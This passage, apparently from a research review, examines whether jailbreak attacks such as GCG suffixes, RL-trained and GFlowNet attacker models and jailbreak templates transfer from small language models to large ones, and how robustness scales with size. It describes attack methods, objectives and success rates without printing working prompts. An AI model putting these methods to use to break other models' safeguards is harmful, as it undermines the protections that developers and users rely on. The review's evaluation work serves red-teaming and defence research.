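DistilLlama2 looks safer than Starling on these figures, but the order reversed under GCG. The suffixes reached high gains on DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and Vicuna within the first few steps of the search, while gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling rose slowly and ended low. A small model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to an optimised attack, and presumably a worse predictor of another model's resistance.

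The comparison between DistilLlama2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat is the best controlled in the paper. Both come from the same untuned model, and the team trained DistilLlama2 with Llama 2's chat format and system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). They differ in how they were trained. One possible reason for the gap is that a model trained only on good answers never learns which answers are bad, so its refusals may depend on a request looking like a typical harmful one, but the experiment doesn't test this. Meta also put far more data and effort into safety training than a small research team could, which might matter as much as the method.

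The comparison across the other models is harder to interpret because their system messages differed. The team gave Llama 2 and Starling a long message telling the model to avoid harmful content, whereas Vicuna and Guanaco had a generic one about being helpful and polite. OpenChat-3.5-7B also had the long message, which may well explain why it sometimes resisted despite having no preference training. The message can't explain all the resistance, since Gemma resisted without any system message.

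DistilLlama2 also tests the distillation idea, although Meade's team didn't build it for that purpose. If imitating a model's answers were enough to produce a good proxy, suffixes optimised on DistilLlama2 should have worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Almost nothing transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat from the study's 20 other sets of source models either. Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may have helped in 2023, but imitation isn't sufficient for transfer.

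For a tester, matching the target's safety training comes before matching its size. A small model trained only on examples of refusals will probably make a preference-trained target look much weaker than it is.

### What the retest leaves standing

Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 using the original judge, and they state that their findings don't contradict the earlier ones. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had also been through preference training, so such training doesn't guarantee resistance.

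They also don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. They claim that transfer is unreliable, since most GCG runs don't produce a good suffix and suffixes from a given source don't work on a majority of other models. A few failures can't rule out rare successes. If one suffix in ten worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, nine suffixes in a row would still fail about 39% of the time. All 63 suffixes in the study would be less likely to fail together, but a determined attacker could run GCG far more than 63 times.

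Zou's team shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their printed examples to stop working. So when a suffix fails on GPT-4 in 2024, an outsider can't tell whether it never transferred or OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Meade's team mostly set the closed models aside for this reason, which left their main evidence limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters. That evidence shows that suffixes often fail to transfer between models with different training, but it reveals little about transfer to a much larger model.

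### How much of the failure was the optimiser's?

A suffix can fail to transfer because the target is robust or because the search optimised for the wrong thing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the second explains part of the failure. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with one exact string, including the formatting. A model that would comply in different words can still have a high loss, so much of the search goes towards forcing a particular wording. The suffix then depends on how the source model tends to phrase its replies, which differs from model to model.

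They relaxed these demands and ran the search on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three runs per method and 200 requests from HarmBench. The average success rate over seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. The gains were very uneven:

| Target model | Standard GCG | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
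| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

The average rose from 30% to 77% on the four weaker targets, at the top of the table, and from 3% to 15% on the other three. The zeros in the 2024 retest were therefore partly due to the search method, because a suffix optimised on another model can work against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. Most attempts on them still failed, and Yang and colleagues list transfer to stronger models among the problems they haven't solved.

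It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better optimised tokens. The relaxed version also rewords the request, and the part of the method that does this produced nearly all of the gain, bringing the average to 44.8% on its own. The main comparison has no row for the reworded request without the optimised tokens, and its figures are raw success rates, not ASR gains. Some of the rise could therefore come from the new wording, which would require no search on a small model.

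The success rate on the source model also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had looked fairly robust under standard GCG, but that result reflected the limits of GCG more than the robustness of the model. A tester who used the 31.5% figure to predict how vulnerable a larger Llama would be would have badly underestimated the vulnerability of even the small one.

Both this work and that of Ball and colleagues suggest that suffixes transfer better from a robust model to a weak one than the other way. Ball's team found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, worked on Qwen 2.5, with three billion, more often than the reverse. Llama was the better defended of the two. This is a problem for anyone testing a flagship model through a small open proxy, because the proxy is usually the less robust model.

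*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the study whose suffixes almost never worked on GPT-5, gives another reason not to rely on GCG. It compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which an attacker model writes readable prompts, drops the weak ones and refines the rest. TAP needs only black-box access, yet it succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. The researchers attribute GCG's lower rate to unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget. TAP also succeeded about 5% of the time when run directly on GPT-5, so GPT-5 had weaknesses that the suffixes from small models mostly missed.

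## Attackers trained against a two-billion-parameter model

A run of GCG produces one suffix, whereas an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can write thousands of prompts in ordinary English with very little compute. It needs only the target's replies, not its gradients. Training the attacker takes most of the compute, because the target has to answer every prompt the attacker tries. This gives testers another reason to search on a small model and then try the resulting prompts on others. One team did so with Gemma-2b-it, a safety-trained Google model with two billion parameters, and replayed the prompts on ten other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

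### How the training works and why it collapses

The training builds on the loop that Perez and colleagues used, in which an attacker writes a prompt, the target answers and a classifier scores the answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The score serves as the attacker's reward, and after each round the program adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more probable.

Over many rounds, the attacker learns to maximise

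average score − λ × D(attacker, original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's output has moved from what the same model wrote before training. The weight λ sets the price of moving away. Without this penalty, the attacker may drift into gibberish that happens to fool the classifier.

Suppose one prompt scores 0.98 and a hundred others score 0.95. An attacker rewarded only for its score gets the highest average by writing the first prompt every time. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) blame the collapse partly on this and partly on the lack of any reward for trying something new. Once a prompt works, training makes the attacker write it more often and explore less. Raising λ keeps the output more varied, but in their tests it also made the attacks less effective.

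The attacker that repeatedly generated questions about being invisible for DeepMind's chatbot was a mild case of collapse. Collapse is a nuisance for a developer testing the real target, but it is worse for someone using a proxy, because the large model may not share the one weakness the attacker has found.

### A reward for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two terms to the reward. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being less predictable. A novelty term rewards prompts that differ from everything the attacker has written so far, both in wording (few shared word sequences) and in meaning (distant sentence embeddings). The reward for a prompt falls each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has to try different ones.

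Their attacker was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Against Dolly-v2-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, it found more successful prompts, and more varied ones, than an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is about fifty times its size. As in Perez and colleagues' work, though, the small model was the attacker, not a stand-in for the target.

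The 196 successes look less impressive in the examples Hong and colleagues print. The prompts are harmless questions, and the replies are mostly clumsy attempts at caution. Asked about the life of a Chinese cook, Llama 2 replied that such a cook has no personal life or experiences. The classifier rated this reply 88% likely to be toxic. The reply is faulty and arguably insulting, but it has little to do with whether the model would help someone commit a crime.

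A reward based on a classifier makes this kind of problem worse. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, it will flag about 1% of those in a random sample, but rewarding an attacker for high scores trains it to trigger these errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, saw this happen when they trained an attacker with the hate-speech classifier from Hong's other experiments. The classifier gave scores of 0.72 to 0.96 to replies in which Llama-2-7B-Chat plainly refused. Llama-Guard, the judge in Meade's retest, scored the same refusals at 0.02 or less.

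The novelty method found no successful prompts on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-2b-it when Llama-Guard was the judge. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety-trained models answer so few harmful prompts that the attacker rarely gets a reward to learn from.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues gave the attacker a different aim. In a generative flow network (GFlowNet), the attacker should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that a prompt with half the reward of another turns up half as often. With their settings, the reward is roughly

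R(x) = s(x)^10 × p_ref(x)

where s(x) is the classifier's score for the target's answers to prompt x, and p_ref(x) is the probability that the original attacker would write x, which favours natural sentences. The tenth power makes the attacker choosy. Between two equally natural prompts, one that scores 0.9 should appear about a third as often as one that scores 1, and one that scores 0.5 about a thousandth as often. But all the prompts that score near 1 keep their share.

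To reach this distribution, training minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the program estimates Z as it goes.

This aim is close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Attacks* that with the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal attacker for the usual objective also spreads its probability over many prompts. That attacker is hard to reach in training. With the GFlowNet loss, the attacker can learn from stored prompts as well as new ones, so it doesn't forget an old success as soon as it finds a better one.

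The GFlowNet attacker had a success rate of only 11.57% against Gemma-2b-it, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They collected every high-scoring, sufficiently natural prompt that the attacker had written during training, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. This raised the success rate to 85.16%. In a run against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took about two.

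### The prompts on ten other models

The attackers here were again small GPT-2 models, and Gemma-2b-it was the only model they trained against. Lee and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 prompts and replayed them on the other models. They also tried a few-shot baseline, in which GPT-2 saw five harmful requests from existing collections and wrote another in the same vein, with no training against Gemma or any other target. The last column is the lead of the diverse method, GFlowNet with the second stage, over that baseline:

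| Model | Plain reinforcement learning | Few-shot baseline | Diverse method | Lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it (source) | 98.45% | 18.31% | 85.16% | 67 points |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 0% | 17.47% | 77.16% | 60 points |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0% | 24.89% | 67.84% | 43 points |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 0% | 19.57% | 61.94% | 42 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 8.13% | 27.39% | 19 points |
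| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 7.86% | 24.28% | 16 points |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0% | 7.71% | 22.94% | 15 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 8.51% | 29.98% | 21 points |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0% | 20.34% | 52.01% | 32 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.81% | 25.48% | 66.63% | 41 points |
| Starling-7B-beta | 0% | 27.31% | 67.21% | 40 points |

Plain reinforcement learning looked like the stronger attack in the top row, but it failed completely on nine of the ten other models, including a revised version of Gemma-2b-it with the same number of parameters. An attacker can reach a 98% success rate by exploiting many weaknesses or only one, so a tester can't use the score to identify attackers that have collapsed. Among those that haven't, a higher score on Gemma-2b-it mostly went with higher scores on other models.

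The column for plain reinforcement learning is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation on Mistral is only 0.76 points. Five separately trained attackers would presumably have settled on different prompts and had very different success rates on Mistral. The five runs are therefore probably five batches of prompts from one attacker that kept writing nearly the same prompt. If so, the column reports results for roughly one prompt, which worked only on Mistral. Another training run might have produced a prompt that worked on six models or on none.

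The diverse method's prompts did transfer, though at very different rates. Lee and colleagues replayed all 1,024 prompts, including the 15% that had failed on Gemma-2b-it, so their figures are overall success rates, but these still put limits on the transfer rate. On Llama-3-70B, 52% of the prompts succeeded. At most 15 percentage points of that can come from prompts that had failed on Gemma-2b-it, so between 44% and 61% of the prompts that worked on Gemma-2b-it also worked on Llama-3-70B. The same calculation gives 10% to 27% for Llama-2-70B.

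### Two families, two directions

The attack success rate falls slightly with size in Llama 2, from 27% on the 7B version to 23% on the 70B version, but rises in Llama 3 from 30% to 52%. A tester who had measured only the two small Llamas would have expected similar rates on the two large ones, but the attacks succeeded more than twice as often on the large Llama 3 as on the large Llama 2.

The few-shot baseline helps explain the rise in Llama 3. Its prompts had nothing to do with Gemma, yet their success rate also more than doubled, from 8.51% on the 8B version to 20.34% on the 70B version. The larger model seems to have been more likely to answer such requests in general, so the rise is weak evidence of weaknesses shared with Gemma in particular. The diverse method's success rate was 3.5 times the baseline's on the 8B version but only 2.6 times on the 70B version. Size may also not be the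 cause of the rise, since these are only two models and Meta may well have tuned them differently.

The baseline also shows how much the search on Gemma added. Of the 52% on Llama-3-70B, about 20 points were available to anyone who gave GPT-2 a few examples, and training against a small model bought the other 32. That is a substantial gain. (The baseline's own score on Gemma-2b-it is less certain, since a fuller version of the table in the same paper gives it as 26.71%. The figures for the other models agree.)

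In the Gemma rows, Gemma-7b-it answered more of the baseline's requests than Gemma-2b-it did, but fewer of the trained attacker's. Some of what the attacker had learned was apparently specific to the two-billion-parameter model and did not work on the larger one.

### Many of the attacks are just requests

Most of the prompts that Lee and colleagues print are undisguised requests, often slightly garbled. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered one about growing cannabis with gardening advice, and Llama-Guard scored the exchange at 0.96. A Llama 3 model wrote a silly fake news story about a Trump skyscraper in the Grand Canyon, which scored 0.98. Other examples are worse, such as a request for a plan to attack a university, but the collection as a whole is close to the borderline of what developers want a model to refuse.

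The attacker is therefore largely searching for topics on which the target will answer and Llama-Guard will flag the answer. Such topics should transfer well to any model whose developer set similar limits, even without a hidden flaw in the network. A model may also score badly because its developer permits answers about cannabis that Llama-Guard flags.

In another test, a GPT-2 attacker trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded with 65% of its prompts on GPT-4o, compared with about 63% on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. This is a striking result for such small models, but there is no few-shot baseline for GPT-4o to compare it with. Since the attacks worked slightly better on GPT-4o than on the model the attacker was trained against, many of them were probably requests that GPT-4o would have answered anyway.

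The prompts can still be useful to a developer, who may want to know about every topic on which the model is too willing. Lee and colleagues also found a way to adapt them to a new target without repeating the search. They kept the prompts from the search on Gemma-2b-it, scored them again on the new target, and trained a new attacker to imitate the ones that worked there. This beat direct transfer on all five models they tried. It can also make use of prompts that Gemma resisted but the new target does not. The new target still has to answer every saved prompt once, but this takes far less computation than a new search.

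### Does the diverse attacker collapse too?

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still settle on easy subjects. One attacker produced many different sentences, but nearly all were about finding out where somebody lives. The usual diversity measure, the distance between sentence embeddings, did not reflect this. To take away the easy successes, the team periodically trains the target to refuse every attack found so far, resets the attacker and resumes the search, which leaves only the harder weaknesses to find. Five rounds of this added about 6% to the training time.

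To compare the two methods, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse the new method's, then attacked each copy with the other method. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary GFlowNet's. The ordinary GFlowNet had evidently missed many effective attacks, even on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

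Yun and colleagues also report that their results transfer to models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they tested the transfer of a defence rather than of attacks. They trained nine other models to refuse the prompts they had found on Qwen2.5-1.5B, then attacked those models with prompts from all the methods. The models resisted more than 97% of the attacks. This is useful to a developer who wants cheap training data, and it doesn't require results on the small model to predict anything about the large one. But the comparison leaves out the nine models before training, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked on them then.

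The judge is a weak point here too. One of the successful "attacks" asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which Llama-Guard classified as specialised advice. Training a model on such examples could teach it to refuse innocent medical questions. The team checked that Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its scores on general benchmarks, but those test knowledge and reasoning and wouldn't detect such refusals.

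### The same success rate from 3 attacks or 134

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace part of the remaining collapse to the estimate of Z, which is unreliable when the rewards are noisy. Their method compares prompts in pairs and minimises

(log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. The program ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to prompts that contain too many improbable tokens.

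The team also counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings. On the source, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a standard reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded with 91.70% of its prompts, but these amounted to only 3 distinct attacks. The new method succeeded with 92.55% and produced 134. They then replayed prompts on four other models. The table gives success rates, with the number of distinct attacks in brackets:

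| Model | Few-shot baseline | Ordinary GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (source) | 2.5% (21) | 93.8% (18) | 92.6% (134) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% (24) | 11.3% (3) | 15.0% (35) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% (30) | 32.2% (6) | 15.0% (52) |
| Qwen3-4B | under 1% (4) | 3% (3) | 18% (37) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9% (78) | 31% (6) | 51% (90) |

(The paper prints the new method's last two rates as 0.18 and 0.51 in a column of percentages. They must be fractions, because 90 distinct attacks out of 1,024 prompts is already nearly 9%.)

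Two attackers with almost the same score against the source model again performed very differently against other models. Qwen3-4B wasn't an especially easy target, even though it has the same developer as the source model. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, was the most vulnerable and also answered the most few-shot prompts. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern.

Results varied widely between repeat runs here. On Llama 3.2, the ordinary GFlowNet averaged 32% across three trials, with a standard deviation of 32 points, and the new method averaged 15%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A single lucky run could account for either average, so Kwon and colleagues can't say much about which method transfers better to Llama 3.2. This variation also makes the tiny standard deviations in the 2024 transfer table look even more like the result of sampling repeatedly from one attacker.

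The new method's success rate on the source model remained high, at 93.6%, when the team rescored the attacks with ShieldGemma, a different safety classifier from Llama-Guard. Its success was therefore not due only to errors peculiar to Llama-Guard, although both classifiers may have a low threshold for what counts as harmful.

### Carrying over the attacker instead of the prompts

A trained attacker can also write new prompts for a new purpose. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a written goal, such as getting the target to produce insults, along with a specific example and a suggested disguise. They generated more than 36,000 such instructions for training. The variety of instructions had some of the same effect as a novelty reward. Adding an explicit reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others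 collapse.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attackers on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. On the kinds of goal used in training, the best attacker's success rate was 85%, compared with 33.89% for the same model without training. On six new goals, including malware and code that relies on non-existent packages, it was 29.35% compared with 20.87%, so most of what the attacker had learned was tied to the goals it had trained on. Another checkpoint scored lower in training but reached 37.8% on the new goals. The only large model in the study, Mixtral 8x22B, was used for training but not for testing, so the results don't show whether an attacker trained against a small model succeeds against a large one.

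OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, which should discourage an attacker from relying on the quirks of any one model. Training against several models is not enough by itself to make attacks transfer, however. Kwon and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-R1, an eight-billion-parameter attacker that its developers had trained on eight models, and it succeeded less than 5% of the time on each of their four transfer targets. Its few successes were varied, with 16 to 46 distinct attacks per model, so the problem was a lack of effective prompts rather than collapse.

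## The same attack on small and large members of one model family

Even if attack prompts don't transfer from a small model to a large one, the two may be about equally hard to attack. Researchers test this by attacking several sizes of one model directly, with the same effort, and comparing success rates. Larger models were harder to attack in some experiments, easier in others and about the same in the rest. Much of this variation comes from whether the models had safety training and which attack the researchers used.

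### People against four kinds of model

An early comparison used people as the attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They collected 38,961 attacks, mostly conversations of one to four turns. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it behave like a chatbot
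- a prompted model, with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a model with rejection sampling, which writes 16 replies and shows only the two that a separate preference model scores as least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the preference model scores highly

The team measured success by the workers' ratings of their own attacks, from 0 to 4, and by the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. The preference model's scores showed that the RLHF models became clearly harder to attack as they grew, but showed no trend for the other three versions. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four.

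The finding that RLHF models get safer with size therefore depends on the preference model's scores. RLHF trains a model to maximise exactly this kind of score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to score well rather than from becoming safer. The largest RLHF model was also trained with the largest preference model, so its safety training may have been better than that of the smaller models. The workers' ratings are also noisy. When reviewers rated some of the conversations again, their agreement was poor (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and this noise could hide a real trend.

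Three sizes are also very few. If size had no effect and robustness varied slightly for unrelated reasons, three models would still get harder to attack with each increase in size one time in six, and at least one of four versions would show that pattern about half the time. Each RLHF model faced over 2,000 attacks, so sampling error isn't the problem, but more attacks on the same three models can't make up for the missing sizes.

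### HarmBench finds no trend from 7 to 70 billion

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to run 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, with the same requests, reply length and judge. To study the effect of size, they compared results for four of the methods on six model families, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, but attack success rates differed greatly between families.

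GCG succeeded in 31.8% of cases on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% on the 13-billion-parameter version. It succeeded in only 5.9% on a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model that Mazeika's team had trained against GCG. Training against the attack helped far more than extra parameters here, although the advantage was smaller against attacks that don't resemble GCG.

The judge counts an attack as successful whenever the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if, say, the code it writes doesn't work. This makes the comparison between sizes fairer than most, because a small model doesn't look more resistant just because it is less capable. Copyright requests are the exception, because the model has to reproduce the actual text. On those, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the small ones couldn't recite the text.

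The families covered only a tenfold range of sizes, starting at seven billion parameters. The results therefore don't cover models with one or two billion, which many testers would like to use. Averaging over several attacks can also hide a trend that appears with only one of them.

### A factor of 1,500 in size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range. It used ten sizes of Pythia, an open model family, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size in the same way, with the same 300 billion tokens of text in pretraining (the initial training on bulk text). This makes Pythia unusually good for isolating the effect of size, though it was never a strong chatbot. Qwen2.5 is more capable, but its training is less well documented.

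Most of the experiments turned these models into classifiers. The team replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, and fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task. (This slightly shrinks the Pythia models, to between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.) There were six tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
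- Helpful: which of two conversations shows the more helpful assistant?
- Harmless: which of two conversations shows the more harmless assistant?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: is the first word longer than the second?

An attack succeeds if the model labelled the example correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Classification suits this question because even a tiny model can do it. The smallest Pythia labelled 98% of the Spam examples correctly before any attack. Scoring an attack also requires no judge, since the correct label is known.

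All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG here optimises a separate ten-token string for each example. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

On IMDB, GCG's median success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On Spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. The team ran GCG for ten steps on some tasks and two on others to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, so only the trend within each task is meaningful.

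The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and there was no obvious trend on Helpful. Robustness also varied less with size than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributes.

None of the classifiers in either family had been through safety training, and their mixed results cast doubt on any general law linking size alone to robustness. A tester who compared two sizes of Pythia could have concluded that greater size increases robustness, reduces it or has no effect, depending on the task and the sizes chosen.

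The generation task is closer to ordinary red-teaming. The team attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training, with harmful questions from StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered. The attack's success rate fell steadily as model size increased. Without an attack, the smallest model refused only about 56% of the questions, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The team excluded every question that a model had answered without an attack. This probably makes the small model look more robust than it is, because it removes the questions on which its refusals were weakest, so the larger models' real advantage may be bigger than measured.

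Howe and colleagues think safety training explains the steady trend, because larger models learn more from each training example. The experiment can't confirm this, since it didn't include chat models of each size without safety training. But its results fit the RLHF result of Ganguli and colleagues, and it used a judge that the models had not trained against.

### What an attack costs

The same number of GCG steps costs far more on a large model than on a small one, so "the same effort" needs a definition. Howe and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of the computer. For a model with N parameters, reading T tokens takes about 2NT operations, and computing gradients takes another 4NT. Pretraining does both, so for Pythia it costs

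6 × N × 300 billion = 1.8 trillion × N

The team divides the cost of an attack by this number. Take a GCG step that tests 128 candidates on a prompt of 100 tokens. The candidates cost 2N × 12,800 = 25,600N, and the gradient adds about 600N. As a fraction of pretraining, that is

26,200N ÷ (1.8 trillion × N) ≈ 0.000000015

or about 15 billionths. N cancels, so a given number of steps is the same fraction of pretraining for every Pythia model. If a larger model needs a larger fraction, it is harder to attack in a real sense, beyond the higher price of running it.

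By this measure, larger Pythia models are usually harder to attack. In Qwen2.5, attacks on different sizes needed about the same number of steps. The larger Qwen models are still harder targets for an attacker with a fixed amount of compute, but a comparison at a fixed number of steps would show little difference in robustness.

Success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute at every size. If p is the success rate and C the compute, the results roughly follow a straight line:

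log₁₀[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a × log₁₀ C + b

The slope, a, measures how quickly the odds of a successful attack rise with compute. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used 100 times as much compute would multiply the odds of success by 10, for example from a 1% success rate to about 9%. Larger models often had a flatter slope, but not on every task or with every attack. When BEAST attacked Pythia on Spam, larger models had a steeper slope. A comparison between two models can therefore change as the attack gets stronger, and models that look equally safe after ten steps may differ widely in safety after a thousand.

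### Fewer examples, more compute

The next experiments added adversarial training, in which a model learns from successful attacks on it. In each round, the team attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. The team also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 GCG steps to 64. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

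Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, and therefore fewer examples. But they used more compute in total, because training on an example and searching for attacks both cost more on a bigger model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this by reanalysing the team's published data, following a plan registered in advance. To bring GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10%, a Pythia model with N parameters needs

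- a number of training examples proportional to N^−0.42
- compute proportional to N^0.60

A model 100 times as large thus needs about a seventh as many examples but about 16 times the compute. These figures are consistent, because if the compute per example grows in proportion to model size N and the number of examples falls as N^−0.42, the total should grow as N^0.58. Pretraining compute grows 100-fold over the same range, so the compute needed for robustness shrinks relative to pretraining, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

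The exponents are uncertain. To keep total compute similar, Howe's team trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the attack more slowly in the longer runs. Canale notes that this probably overstates the compute small models need and makes the compute exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had 60 rounds, the estimated exponent is 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. Training against RandomToken instead of GCG didn't bring GCG's success rate down to 10% at any model size, so the result applies to this training recipe and not to safety training in general.

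Adversarial training also didn't widen the gap between sizes. Models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but all sizes improved at about the same rate from round to round. This suggests that a training method developed on a small model would probably help the large one too.

### A slope below 1

Howe and colleagues then plotted the compute that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for the defender's adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. For every model on the Spam plot, the slope was below 1, which means that when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own.

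Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5 and that the attacker currently needs 10 units of compute. The attacker's requirement then grows with the square root of the defender's spending:

| Defender's spending | Attacker needs | Attacker has, if it matches the defender's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 units | 10 units |
| 4× | 20 units | 40 units |
| 100× | 100 units | 1,000 units |

When both sides use four times as much compute, the attacker has twice what it needs for a 2% success rate, so its success rate rises above 2%. Extra compute favours the attacker at any fixed model size.

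The slope only describes what happens as both sides use more compute, so it doesn't show that attacks take less compute than defence in absolute terms. The two uses of compute also differ, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker has to run the attack again for every input.

When the target model was larger, the same amount of compute spent on defence forced the attacker to use more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence, and a better attack could reduce the compute an attacker needs.

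### Moving the attack string

A model that has learned to resist strings at the end of a text may still fail when they appear somewhere else. The team tested this on Pythia models trained against suffixes. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. When the attack string came at the very start, no size reliably resisted it. (The prefix test cost much more to run, so the team did it with only one random seed.)

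A tester who relied on a small model to predict how a large one behaves would wrongly conclude that suffix training is useless against strings in a slightly different place, but would correctly conclude that it fails against prefixes.

By contrast, training against RandomToken, a weak attack, helped small models more than large ones. The small models' failure rate under GCG fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve by learning a simple rule, such as treating odd endings as suspicious, while large models already do something like this. Whether or not that explanation is right, a defence that looks promising on a tiny model may add little to a big one.

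### Jailbreaks in newer families

Newer measurements on chat models mostly show a decline with size, though several have serious confounds. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first as they were and then inside published jailbreak templates. These are the results for the two families with three sizes each:

| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with templates | Shift in log-odds |
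|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |

The last column is the change in log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], when the template is added. It varies much less than the gain in percentage points, which ranges from 10.8 for the largest Qwen to 59 for the smallest. So a template seems to multiply the odds of success by a similar factor at every size.

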